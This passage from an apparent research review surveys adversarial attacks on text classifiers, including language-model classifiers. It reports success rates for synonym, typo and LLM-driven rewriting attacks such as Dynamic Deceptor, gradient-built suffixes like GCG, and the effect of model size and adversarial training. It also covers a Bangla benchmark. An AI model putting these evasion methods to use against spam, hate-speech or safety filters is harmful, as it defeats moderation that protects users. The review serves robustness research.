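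Many of the other rates are low compared with TextFooler's, but these attacks were allowed few queries and had no access to the classifier's scores. In the PivotAttack study's human test, ten people judged which attack picked the more sensible words to explain a prediction. They were not asked whether the altered texts had kept their meaning.

Hu and colleagues checked more carefully whether altered texts kept their correct answers. Their 862 questions cover tasks such as content moderation and sorting customer-support requests. A language model reviewed the altered texts and rejected those whose correct answer had changed, and a second model had to confirm some of the rejections. This removed 31% of the synonym substitutions. With up to 256 queries per text, the remaining substitutions turned 9.1% of Jev's correct answers into wrong ones.

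The review relied on language models, which can miss changes of meaning too. Of the 862 reference answers, 586 were Jev's own stable answers. Three other language-model agents had agreed with nearly all answers of that kind, but an error that Jev made consistently could still count as correct if they missed it.

Hu and colleagues also tested the altered texts on eight open models of the same type, without running a new search for each one. The synonym substitutions flipped between 3.2% and 10.4% of those models' correct answers. These are transfer results, and a search on each model might have found more errors.

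The June 2026 study *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* does not test any large language models. Its genetic search lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.24% to 19.51%, a success rate of about 77%, using 133 queries per text and changing 20.74% of the words. On AG's News, accuracy fell only from 95.14% to 73.17%. The attack does not restrict similarity or part of speech, and its mistakes include replacing "the" with "per".

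That attack would also be hard to use on a prompted model that returns only labels. The attack ranks altered texts by the gap between the victim's scores for the correct and wrong labels. Without scores, all texts that have not flipped the label rank equally, so the search has no guidance until one happens to succeed.

### Typos

A search can still find misspellings that make a large model err, but it may need many queries. Hu and colleagues' character attack flipped 24.1% of Jev's correct answers, more than the synonym or paraphrase attacks did. The attack changed letters within words but could not alter digits.

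The character attack also had the largest limit, 1,024 queries per text. Half of its successes needed about 578 queries or more, so a limit of 578 would have reduced its success rate to about 12%. Much of its lead over the other two attacks may therefore come from its higher limit. The same misspellings flipped 6.7% to 12.7% of correct answers when transferred to the eight open models.

DeepWordBug has a lower success rate against the Gemma models in BODEGA, perhaps partly because it does not search for the most damaging letters. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

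PromptAttack, an older method that asks a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase according to fixed instructions, did far worse. When Sultana and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts in any dataset. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that the first change proposed for each text, whether a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase, flipped only 0.8% of Jev's answers in their sample. As with the fixed edits that Hummel and colleagues tried on a small spam filter, such a failure is weak evidence of how well the model would withstand a search.

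### Paraphrase and free rewriting

The two studies reach very different results for paraphrase. Hu and colleagues rewrote one segment of each text, using at most 64 queries. This flipped 8.0% of Jev's correct answers and 5.3% to 13.6% of those from the eight open models. The paraphrases passed review 93% of the time, the highest rate of the three attacks on wording.

Sultana and colleagues use language models to rewrite the whole text over up to eight rounds. In their more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one model suggests why the victim chose its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. The simpler attack leaves the strategy to the rewriting model. The victim returns only labels. The table gives success rates for PromptAttack and Dynamic Deceptor.

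| Texts | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | GPT-4o: Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B: PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.00% | 51.51% | 0% | 63.54% |
| Second spam dataset | 0% | 47.36% | 0% | 61.28% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 96.81% | 1.14% | 98.88% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.00% | 0% | 86.00% |
| False news statements | 1.15% | 65.48% | 0% | 100% |

In these tests, the same model rewrote and classified the texts. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts and Llama-3-70B classified them, the success rate ranged from 47.81% to 93.10%, so the attack does not depend on using one model for both.

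Some of these rewrites are probably not adversarial examples. Sultana and colleagues inspected them and found that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive. Spam messages often had placeholders in place of links and phone numbers, and some false news statements gained invented scenarios. A classifier may be right to accept a softened comment. The researchers' similarity check missed many such changes because it relied on a language model, and they did not have people relabel the results.

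The transfer results could have the same explanation. Sultana and colleagues gave the successful rewrites to other classifiers, which mislabelled between 68.49% and 100% of them. They interpret this as strong transfer. But if rewriting removes the abuse from a comment, independent classifiers should also label it non-abusive. Only human labels could distinguish between these explanations.

The rewrites are fluent, so a filter that looks for improbable text seldom catches them. When set to a 1% false alarm rate, such a filter missed more than 95% of Dynamic Deceptor's GPT-4o rewrites in every dataset. Paraphrasing the altered text before classification restored the correct label for about a fifth to a quarter of the GPT-4o spam rewrites, but for only 1% to 2% of the toxic and hateful ones. Sultana and colleagues note that the paraphrasing model itself tends to soften hateful text.

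None of these studies attacked a current general-purpose frontier model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Jev is a specialised decision model. The results therefore cannot show how well the newest prompted models resist typos, synonyms or paraphrases found by search. Developers also use language-model classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of other language models, and those filters can make similar mistakes.

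### Model size and the attacker's budget

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes a classifier safer. They added classification heads to Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, then fine-tuned them. The six classification tasks included spam filtering and IMDB sentiment.

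Howe and colleagues' attacks append a short string of tokens and leave the original words intact. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens, much as HotFlip chooses replacements. BEAST, a query-only attack, uses beam search to build a more fluent string of 25 tokens. These results may not apply to synonym substitution, though Howe and colleagues cite another study in which larger models were somewhat more robust to substitutions.

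Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not others. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. Clean accuracy would not have revealed these differences, since even the smallest Pythia labelled 98% of the spam test set correctly.

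Attack success rates rose smoothly with the attacker's computing budget, both for undefended models and for models with adversarial training. Larger models take more computation to attack, partly because each query uses more. This protects them only against attackers who lack the necessary computing power.

The defender can also use more computation for adversarial training. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool and retrained on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation.

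To compare the two sides, let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attack needs to succeed on 2% of texts. For Pythia on spam, the relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales:

A ≈ k · Dˢ,

where k is a constant for each model size. The slope s was below 1 for every size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would multiply A by only 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubled his budget would then have about 1.41 times what he needed, and would succeed on more than 2% of texts. Even a robust model therefore loses ground if both budgets keep growing at the same rate.

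A larger model shifts the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if that trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested. Larger models trained on adversarial strings at the end of a text stayed fairly robust when the attacker put the string slightly earlier, but no model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

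### Bangla

Most of this evidence comes from English text. Ahmed and colleagues tested Bangla sentiment classifiers in their destroR benchmark, but all five models were fine-tuned encoders. They attacked the models on four datasets, using methods that included TextFooler, BAE, a paraphraser and back-translation through English.

Against models that had already undergone adversarial training, BAE succeeded on 54.2% of texts, TextFooler on 32.1%, back-translation on 21.5% and paraphrase on 15.3%, averaged over models and datasets. BAE's success rate was 51.7% after training on examples from every attack and 56.2% after training on paraphrases alone.

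Ahmed and colleagues do not report attack success rates for the same models before adversarial training, so the total benefit is unknown. In a separate test, their paraphrase attack succeeded on about 13% of texts against a BanglaBERT classifier without adversarial training. In the main comparison, the rate for BanglaBERT with adversarial training was 16.3%. The samples and exact models differ, but the results give no sign of a large benefit against paraphrase.

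Training an encoder specifically on Bangla did not make it more robust. BAE succeeded in 40.2% of attacks on MuRIL, which covers several Indian languages, compared with 58.6% on BanglaBERT and 64.2% on BanglishBERT. Ahmed and colleagues credit MuRIL's broader vocabulary of subword tokens but did not test that explanation. Although they used a single random seed, MuRIL also had the lowest attack success rates under TextFooler, paraphrase and back-translation.

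Ahmed and colleagues required altered texts to meet a minimum similarity to the originals, as measured by a sentence encoder, but had no human readers check them. The encoder can overestimate similarity for short Bangla sentences, and one of the printed paraphrases counts as a success even though it changes the meaning. BAE's high success rate calls for particular caution because readers of its English texts in Dyrmishi's study often disagreed with the original label. Ahmed and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card and did not test the robustness of larger models in Bangla.
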